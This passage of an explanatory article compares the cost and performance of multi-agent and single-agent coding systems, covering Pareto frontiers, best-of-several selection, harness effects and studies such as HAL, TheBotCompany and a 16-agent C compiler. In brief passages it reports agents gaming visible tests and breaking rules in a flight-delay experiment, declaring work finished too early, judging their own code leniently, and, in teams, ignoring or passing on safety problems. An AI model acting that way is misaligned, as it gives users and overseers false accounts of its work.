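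If there are no such curves, researchers can plot each system's average cost against its score and find the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no cheaper system matches or beats. At cached prices, the frontier for the four systems here consists of GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5 in the minimal harness, and OneManCompany. Claude Code isn't on it because Sonnet 4.5 in the minimal harness scored higher for less money. Without caching for the single agents, Sonnet 4.5 in the minimal harness drops out too, because OneManCompany then costs less and scores higher. A system's place on the frontier can therefore depend on a harness setting, even when the 50 programs it produced are the same.

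*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that a user can also mix two systems by choosing between them at random for each task. Sending about 63% of PRDBench's projects to GPT-5.2 and the rest to OneManCompany would cost about $3.06 per project, the same as Sonnet 4.5 in the minimal harness. The expected score would be 70.6%, compared with Sonnet's 69.19%. The 1.4-point difference is far too small to matter here, but on a larger benchmark this check can show that a system on the frontier is still a poor choice.

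The fourth measure is the cost per completed project, which is the total cost divided by the number of complete projects. It is easy to understand but can point to the wrong system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per project | $1 | $6 |
| Cost of 50 projects | $50 | $300 |
| Complete projects | 10 | 40 |
| Cost per complete project | $5.00 | $7.50 |

System A costs less to run, but it leaves 40 projects unfinished, and rerunning it may not help if those projects are too hard for it. If a programmer charges $100 to finish each failed project, the total cost is $4,050 with System A and $1,300 with System B.

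The better choice depends on what a failure costs. If a system costs *c* per project and completes a share *p* of them, and each failure costs *F*, the expected total per project is c + (1 − p)F. System B is cheaper overall when

F > (6 − 1) / (0.8 − 0.2) ≈ $8.33.

System B completes 30 more projects than System A for an extra $250, so each extra success costs about $8.33. Someone who loses nothing when a project fails might reasonably choose System A, but a failed project costs almost any business more than $8.33.

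We can't calculate this measure for PRDBench without counts of complete projects. Dividing the cost by the criterion score gives $1.31 for GPT-5.2 and $8.16 for OneManCompany, but these figures mean little because criterion scores give credit for programs that only partly work.

### Several attempts for the price of one team

A user could run a single agent several times and keep the best program, rather than pay for a team. On the cached estimates, OneManCompany's $6.91 would pay for two runs of Sonnet 4.5 in the minimal harness or eight runs of GPT-5.2. If this did as well as the team, the team's score would show only that more computing helps, and organising the agents would be unnecessary.

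Keeping the best result requires a selector, which is a person, a model or a set of tests that chooses between the programs. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing a project, and its two attempts are independent. Both programs work 36% of the time, and exactly one works 48% of the time. If the selector picks the working program with probability *s* when there is only one, the chance of ending up with a working program is

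0.36 + 0.48s.

A selector that picks at random (*s* = 0.5) gives 60%, so the second run adds nothing. One that is right 80% of the time gives 74.4%, and a perfect one gives 84%, which is the pass@2 score.

Selecting among programs is easier in PRDBench than in ordinary work because the test plan is visible. A script could run the plan's unit tests on every program at almost no cost, and a model could check the output against the other criteria. But selecting by visible tests favours programs that pass those tests without meeting the requirements, just as keeping the best of several runs favoured rule-breaking in the flight-delay experiment.

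The benchmark's own judge shouldn't select the program whose score is reported. If the judge makes random mistakes, choosing the program with the higher score favors programs whose scores were raised by those mistakes, so the reported score will be too high.

The budget should also include the selector's cost. PRDBench's first judge cost an average of $2.68 per project. Two runs of Sonnet 4.5 at $3.06 each, plus two evaluations at that price, would cost $11.48, well over the team's $6.91. PRDJudge is a much smaller model and may be cheaper, and a script would be cheaper still.

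A fair test of OneManCompany would therefore include this method, using Sonnet 4.6 and spending at most $6.91 per project on runs and selection combined.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is the largest public effort to report cost alongside accuracy. For the paper of the same name, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

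Higher spending often didn't improve accuracy. The most expensive model was on the Pareto frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. More reasoning effort, which usually means more output tokens, didn't raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The model and the harness both differed, so it's unclear which caused the ninefold difference in cost. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings are old, but the variation in cost is a good reason to keep reporting cost.

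Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated HAL's published costs from the logs in November 2026. Most were about right, but two runs of Anthropic models had apparently counted cached tokens twice. One had a published cost of $489.29, 11.7 times the recalculated $41.76. Another 16 runs used OpenAI's o3 and were priced at its old rates, which were five times the current ones. Either error could push a good system off the frontier.

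Srinivasan and Menzies also tested whether the more expensive systems on the frontier were really better by comparing each system with the next more expensive one on seven benchmarks' frontiers. In 27 of the 35 comparisons, they could not rule out chance as the reason for the gain in accuracy. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the most accurate system cost $170.78 for 48 tasks, while another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower. Even that gap could have been due to chance after they corrected for the large number of comparisons.

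The small number of tasks explains much of this. Even if one system passes every task on which the two differ, there must be at least six such tasks for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Six tasks amount to 12.5 percentage points on 48 tasks, or 12 points on PRDBench's 50 projects if each simply passes or fails. In practice the gap has to be larger, because each system usually passes some tasks that the other fails.

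When a gap is unresolved, the cheaper system may still be worse. On that benchmark, Srinivasan and Menzies could be fairly confident for only 4.8% of the pairs that the true difference was under 10 points. A buyer who reads "no significant difference" as "no difference" could lose far more on failed work than they save on tokens.

### Cheaper ways to find out

Testing all 34 systems on all 48 tasks cost about $5,400, more than many companies would spend on choosing an agent. Srinivasan and Menzies therefore tried successive halving, which tests every system on a small budget, drops the worse half, and spends the next part of the budget on the rest. In simulations with the recorded results, this took about $354 to reach their target of choosing, 80% of the time, an affordable system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best affordable one. The simulations assumed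 that the evaluator knew each task's cost in advance, and without that knowledge the method's advantage over simpler ones was smaller.

Evaluators who test only some tasks to save money can also misjudge the cost of the full benchmark. Tasks of medium difficulty are the most useful for telling systems apart, because every system passes the easy ones and fails the hard ones. But the 20 hardest tasks cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for the medium ones. In simulations using only medium tasks, the estimated cost of the whole benchmark was about 20% too low. A company with difficult projects would also underestimate its costs if it relied on medium tasks, and its most expensive attempts would be the ones most likely to fail.

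Systems with similar success rates can differ in cost. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex different sets of tools on the same tasks. Replacing all of Codex's usual tools with a single one for running code cut its cost on SWE-bench repairs by 19.9%, while its success rate stayed about the same. The same change seemed to raise Claude Code's repair costs by 14.4%, though this could be chance. On tasks that Claude Code solved with every set of tools, the increase was only 4.1%, so most of the extra money went on tasks it never solved or solved only some of the time.

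Caching also affects any such comparison. The cost of the first run includes storing the harness's standard instructions, and later runs can read them at a discount, so the order of the runs changes their cost. The companies offer no setting that forces every run to start without a cache, so Yang, Yu and Desell adjusted the costs as if those instructions had already been cached for every run.

### Time, human review and falling prices

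A cheap system may still be slow. GPT-5.2 took 15 minutes per PRDBench project, Sonnet 4.5 in the minimal harness took 33, and Claude Code took 50. Time doesn't always rise with token use. Qwen Code used 3.1 million input tokens and took 20 minutes in the first round, but used 1 million and took 2 hours and 40 minutes in the second. Fu and colleagues suspect that processes such as repeated checks caused the delay. Yu and colleagues' results table has no times for OneManCompany.

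Elapsed time is harder to compare than cost because it depends on how busy the AI company's servers are. Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of machines at once and sometimes hit request limits, so they warn that their times may not represent normal use. Users can also pay for speed, as with Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2, which produces output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. A fair comparison of times should therefore report which mode each system used and how many agents worked in parallel.

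Human review can cost more than the tokens. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to test each PRDBench program, not counting the time to write a report. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, that is $30 to $60 per project, compared with $6.91 for the team's tokens. Neither the $6.91 nor HAL's costs include human review. The $3.85 difference between the team and the best single agent would pay for less than four minutes of review, so the team is cheaper if its programs save a reviewer even five minutes. If they take longer to understand, the single agent could be better value even with more failed criteria.

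Prices also change faster than benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output. At those prices, the $3.06 run would cost $1.66. But newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens, which raises the figure to $2.16. The real cost could be higher or lower, because a newer model would also take a different number of steps.

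Caching errors matter more with the newest models because their discount on cached tokens is larger. A cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one on Sonnet 4.5, a twentieth on Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. Without token counts, a dollar figure soon can't be compared with other results. If Yu and colleagues published the team's fresh, cached and output token counts for each model, readers could recalculate the $6.91 at later prices and compare it with the cost of a single agent at the same prices.

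## Do several agents beat one agent with the same model and budget?

A multi-agent system comes with its own harness, so an experiment that sets a team against a single agent may really be comparing two harnesses. PRDBench's March 2026 results give an idea of how much this could matter. Only two models ran in both the minimal harness and a harness from the model's own maker:

| Model and round | Minimal harness | Maker's own harness |
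|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, first round | 69.19% | 56.65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, second round | 56.40% | 70.25% |
| Qwen3-Coder, first round | 43.84% | 39.91% |
| Qwen3-Coder, second round | 48.29% | 35.95% |

Fu and colleagues think that the makers' harnesses make the first draft worse because their rules for using tools are complicated, but help with repairs. Qwen3-Coder fits only the first half of this explanation, because in the second round it lost about four points in its maker's harness and gained more than four in the minimal one. On the earlier assumption about how project scores vary, Claude's first-round gap of 12.5 points is slightly larger than the margin of error, and Qwen's gap of 3.9 points is well within it. Still, Claude's gap is between two single agents, and it is almost as large as OneManCompany's 15.5-point lead.

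Estimates of the effect's size vary across other benchmarks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites studies in which the best and worst harness were 4.9, 23.8 and 27.4 points apart with the same model or models. In the study with the widest gap, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so some of these gaps reflect how well researchers connected the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of harness explained 0.3%.

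The harness can affect token use much more than the score. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a more extreme case from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% with 3.9 million input tokens in one harness and 52.1% with 256.9 million in another.

A harness matters most when the model has little context to work with. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model 20,480 tokens of context and eight minutes per task. One version of the harness kept the whole conversation in order, while the other shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. Most harness improvements have smaller effects, such as the rise from 59.4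 to 63.0 on PACE-Bench. Dividing a task among several agents also gives each one a shorter context, so a team could beat a single agent whose context is badly managed for the same reason that Lewis's second version beat the first.

### What both sides need in common

The conditions for a fair rerun of OneManCompany apply to any comparison between a team and a single agent. Both sides need the same model, reasoning setting, tools, information, judge and computer limits. They also need the same total budget, which must cover every agent in the team and be one the single agent can use. To draw conclusions about single agents and teams in general, researchers also need to test several designs of each, because a result from one badly organised team is weak evidence about other teams.

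"The same budget" can mean the same time, money, tokens or number of steps, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose a share *f* of the work on the expense tracker can go to *n* agents in parallel, and coordination adds extra work *h*, which nobody can do in parallel. If a single agent needs one unit of time and money, the team needs

time = (1 − f) + f/n + h and cost = 1 + h.

If three agents split 60% of the work in parallel and coordination adds 15%, the team finishes in 75% of the time one agent would take, at 115% of the cost. A comparison at equal time therefore favours the team even if its work is no better, while at equal cost the team does worse unless dividing the work also improves the program.

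### One agent, two agents or three

In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) came closest to these conditions in an experiment on whole programs. They built a single agent and two teams of agents on the same software, SWE-agent, so all three systems had the same tools. The tasks came from 50 Python packages averaging 2,011 lines of code each. The agents received a requirements document but no tests.

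The single agent alternated between writing code and testing it. In the two-agent team, a developer wrote the whole program without testing it, then a tester wrote tests and fixed the faults. The three-agent team added a designer, who wrote a detailed plan for the developer. Each system could take up to 200 steps per project. An AI judge checked every requirement three times and counted it as met only if all three verdicts agreed.

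| System | Requirements met, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cost per project | Requirements met, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 42.97% | $6.48 | 48.46% | $6.67 |
| Developer and tester | 53.50% | $7.05 | 45.47% | $6.22 |
| Designer, developer and tester | 32.79% | $4.85 | 22.63% | $5.86 |

In Zeng and colleagues' results, the two-agent team led the single agent by 10.5 points with Pro but trailed it by three with Flash, so which one scores higher depends on the model. They average the two models and conclude that the two-agent team works best. Even the 10.5-point gap could be due to chance if project scores vary as much as assumed for PRDBench, though a paired comparison might show whether it is.

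Zeng and colleagues suggest that the single agent lost track of the overall task. It wrote its first test at about step 12, compared with step 28 for the two-agent team, and then tended to keep making small repairs while whole requirements went unmet. This doesn't explain why Flash did better alone. They also suspect that Pro often declared its work finished too early, which could explain the difference between the models. In a team, a tester always checks the work after the developer stops. The two-agent team with Pro wrote 57% more code than the single agent in about the same number of steps. Flash was less likely to stop early and took 153 steps on average when it worked alone. Telling a single Pro agent to reread the requirements before finishing might therefore have achieved much of the improvement that came from adding a tester.

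The designer seems to have hurt the team's results. According to Zeng and colleagues, the developer had both the plan and the requirements document but treated the plan as the authority. If the designer's plan omitted the tracker's monthly report, the developer would probably omit it too. With Pro, the three-agent team also spent 25% less than the single agent, which may explain part of its deficit. With Flash, it spent only 12% less but met fewer than half as many requirements.

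Zeng and colleagues capped the number of steps and did not set equal budgets, but the costs of the single agent and the two-agent team were within 9% of each other.

### Five hard problems

*TheBotCompany* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a team that can work on a program for days. One permanent manager plans the next milestone, a second hires workers to build it, and a third checks the result. If the third manager rejects a milestone, the second tries again with half as many work cycles. The workers take turns, so the team gains no speed from parallel work.

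The researchers compared the team with Claude Code on the five hardest problems in ProjDevBench, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both. The automatic tests give up to 80 points per problem:

| Problem | TheBotCompany | Claude Code | Output tokens per submission, relative to Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.0 | 0.0 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 61.4 | 68.2 | 2.11 |
| 15 | 71.1 | 62.2 | 1.21 |
| 16 | 62.9 | 80.0 | 5.41 |
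| 17 | 22.4 | 7.5 | 3.22 |
| Average | 53.2 | 43.6 | 1.65 |

The team's whole lead comes from problem 3, since both systems average 54.5 on the other four. The team attempted each problem only once, so a second attempt at problem 3 could change the conclusion.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the 9.6-point lead directly to coordination, because both systems used the same model. But the team of agents also had a different harness and kept notes from one session to the next. It worked on each problem for between 19 hours and nine days, and Claude Code had no comparable run. Average token use per submission also differed by a factor of 1.65, and the two systems may have submitted different numbers of times, so the difference in total token use could be larger or smaller.

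Problem 16 is a counterexample, because the team used more than five times as many tokens per submission as the single agent and scored 17 points lower. The problem has a compact solution that fits in one session, and Lyu and colleagues found that the team had split it into unnecessary layers. They recommend teams for projects too large for one session. This is reasonable, but confirming it would take more than five problems.

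### Seven frameworks with one model

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven agent frameworks on the 1,200 program descriptions from ChatDev's makers. All seven used the model DeepSeek-v3.1 and could take up to 100 steps. The best framework, the single-agent OpenHands, scored 0.47 out of 1 for quality. The two multi-agent frameworks, AgentOrchestra and OWL, each scored 0.36.

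Running the whole set cost $292 with AgentOrchestra, $40 with OpenHands, $21 with OWL and $13 with GPTswarm, the cheapest single-agent framework. AgentOrchestra's result is informative despite the unequal spending, because the larger budget should have favoured the team. OWL's result is harder to interpret because it cost about half as much as OpenHands.

The quality score multiplies three measures: how complete the code is, whether it runs, and how closely its text matches the description. None of them measures whether the program does what the user asked. AgentOrchestra had the most complete code (0.86, against 0.60 for OpenHands), but only 55% of its programs ran, while nearly all of OpenHands's did.

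Yin and colleagues also left each framework with its default tools, which affected the results for repairing existing code. The two multi-agent frameworks fixed 10 and 31 of 300 faults, while four of the single-agent frameworks fixed between 142 and 161. But GPTswarm, which works as a single agent, fixed only 15, so teamwork alone doesn't explain the low scores. Yin and colleagues say the three weak frameworks lacked tools for producing correctly formatted patches.

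### Equal time and equal cost

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) measures time and cost while agents build whole code repositories. The main agent may hand parts of the work to subagents that run in parallel. In the long runs, a main agent with subagents was ahead of a single agent at equal time. At equal cost, it overtook the single agent only late in the run, and it did not do so if an edit broke code that depended on the edited code.

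In six shorter pairs of runs, the team had two hours and the single agent had four. The team led after two hours in every pair. After four hours, the single agent had roughly caught up, scoring 66.5 against the team's 70.5 on one task and 71.4 against 69.6 on the other. These differences were no larger than those between repeated runs. The team was therefore better for someone who needed a program within two hours, but had little advantage over a single agent given four.

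The team scored lower than the single agent on NL2Repo-Bench, where agents rebuild Python libraries. The single agent averaged 94.4, the team 90.5, and a team with a cheaper model for the subagents 88.0. The teams cost between 0.9 and 1.4 times as much as the single agent, so even the cheaper subagents didn't save much. However, the single agent's high score left a team little room to improve.

Agents that are allowed to delegate don't always do so. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 delegated work on hard tasks, while Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 never did on the two tasks where the researchers tried them. Anyone comparing "multi-agent mode" with "single-agent mode" therefore needs to check the logs to see whether more than one agent took part.

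### Which tasks suit a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task set and organisation to look for a general rule. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that work separately and pool their answers, agents under a coordinator, agents that discuss the task as equals, and a mixture of the last two. All had the same tools and limit on total iterations, so each member of a team had fewer iterations than a single agent. This is fairer than most comparisons, but total token use could still differ because some iterations use more tokens than others.

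Teams did best on financial analysis. A team with a coordinator averaged 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because different agents could research filings, news and other sources separately. On a planning test set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and agents working separately scored 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for the single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see both, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

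On coding tasks, as on planning tasks, the teams mostly did worse than the single agent, but by much less. On SWE-bench Verified, they scored between 2% and 15% lower in relative terms. On Terminal-Bench, they ranged from 2% higher to 19% lower. Each combination ran on only 20 tasks from each benchmark, so a single task changes the score by five percentage points. The newest models date from 2025. Repairs and command-line tasks are also harder to divide among agents than a new program with separate parts for storage and reports.

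Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, because coordination takes as much effort when there is less left to improve. Zeng and colleagues' two-agent team fits this pattern, since it did better where the single agent scored 43% and worse where it scored 48%, but two results can't confirm a threshold. The 45% threshold can't be applied directly to PRDBench, where single agents reach 69%, because that score is an average over criteria, not a share of tasks solved. The statistical model behind the threshold explains only 37% of the variation in results on new data, although it picked the best kind of organisation in 87% of new cases.

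*DrugCoding* (2026) compares a team of agents with a single agent on scientific programming for drug research, using seven newer models. The team averaged 97.35% and the single agent 96.79%. The team did better with four of the models, and its largest gain was 6.24 points, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the other six models, the team averaged about 0.4 points lower than the single agent.

### What teams gain and lose

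Parallel work speeds up a project only if the parts are independent. Two agents that edit the tracker at the same time can easily create the mismatch between `amount` and `value` that crashed its monthly report. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, teams failed more tests because of breaks like this than single agents did. The number of pairs of agents that could conflict also grows faster than the team, from three pairs with three agents to 120 with 16.

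A fresh context is a more general advantage, because an agent that handles only the report doesn't have to keep the whole history of the storage code in its context. But a single agent can also get a fresh context. When the researchers cleared the single agent's context during its work, it started faster and, on one task, closed most of the gap to the team. The team stayed clearly ahead with both older and newer models on only one task, where the single agent had put most of its code in one file. Dividing the work may have helped on that task by forcing the agents to divide the program too.

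Independent review can find faults that the programmer missed. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the programs passed 93% of the tests that agents had written for their own code, but only 60% of the tests that a separate agent had adapted from the original projects. Some of the adapted tests may have been wrong, but the gap suggests that agents judged their own work too leniently. In TheBotCompany's logs, the checking manager rejected nothing on a database and a Python interpreter, which had exact tests, but rejected 18.6% of the milestones it checked on a program that turns LaTeX documents into PDFs, where success meant looking as similar as possible to a reference. A reviewer adds little when a script can check the work, and PRDBench's visible test plan supplies many such scripts.

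A reviewer that runs on the same model as the programmer may also miss the same faults. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mainly theoretical study of teams with fixed budgets, identifies shared errors as one reason why adding agents can stop helping. For example, if the programmer and the reviewer both assume that the tracker should accept an expense of zero, the review won't catch the fault.

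Agents may also check less carefully because they expect others to do it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) investigated why teams can act less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks. It found that agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having the coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not. The experiments concern safety, not the number of working features, but agents could also overlook a missing export command if each assumes another is responsible for it.

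The designer in Zeng and colleagues' experiment shows how much damage a poor handover can do. But when agents pass on everything instead of a summary, several of them read the same text. In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) measured this overhead in code review, a task that seems well suited to specialists. They compared two teams of agents with single agents that covered the same aspects of quality, running them all with GPT-4o-mini on 328 proposed changes to Java programs.

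| Reviewer | Tokens per review | Fully accurate comments | Comments that request a useful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra Reviewer (18 specialists) | 47,222 | 48.6% | 89.3% |
| Single agent with the specialists' prompts merged | 1,610 | 55.8% | 94.7% |
| Team of agents with one specialist tool each | 35,031 | 74.9% | 79.6% |
| Single agent with all the tools | 3,667 | 63.6% | 97.8% |

The second team used almost ten times as many tokens as its single-agent counterpart, and Hydra Reviewer used 29 times as many. Both teams still lost on most measures, so they would probably have done even worse with an equal budget. The exception is the second team's accuracy, which was 11 points higher than the single agent's. AI judges gave all these scores. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might make better use of specialists or need them less.

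*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that as the number of agents on web projects grew, the number of tokens per agent first fell, then levelled off and rose again. The paper describes the first stage as a gain in efficiency, but total consumption can rise even while each agent uses less. For example, if two agents use 100,000 tokens each and four use 80,000 each, the total rises from 200,000 to 320,000.

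### A C compiler by 16 agents

The most impressive projects by teams of agents are much larger than anything in these experiments. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler over nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines, about 50 times as many as the average project in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, and it can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three types of processor. In a review quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, compares the result to a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong team of undergraduates might produce.

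This shows that a team of agents can build a large, working program without a person actively directing it, but not that the job needed a team, because nobody gave a single agent the same task and budget. Carlini wanted to find the limits of a new way of working, and a control run would have cost up to another $20,000. One agent might also have needed more than seven months to do the work that 16 agents did in two weeks, and a better model would probably have come out before it finished.

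The natural control would be one agent running the sessions one after another, with the same tests and the same notes in the project folder. Each session would start with a fresh context, as the team's did, so the main difference would be that only one agent would edit the code at a time. Researchers could try this on a compiler for a small subset of C, with a few hundred dollars for each side and several runs of both. If the single agent's compiler passed as many tests, the team's advantage would be speed, which could still be worth paying for on a project of this size.
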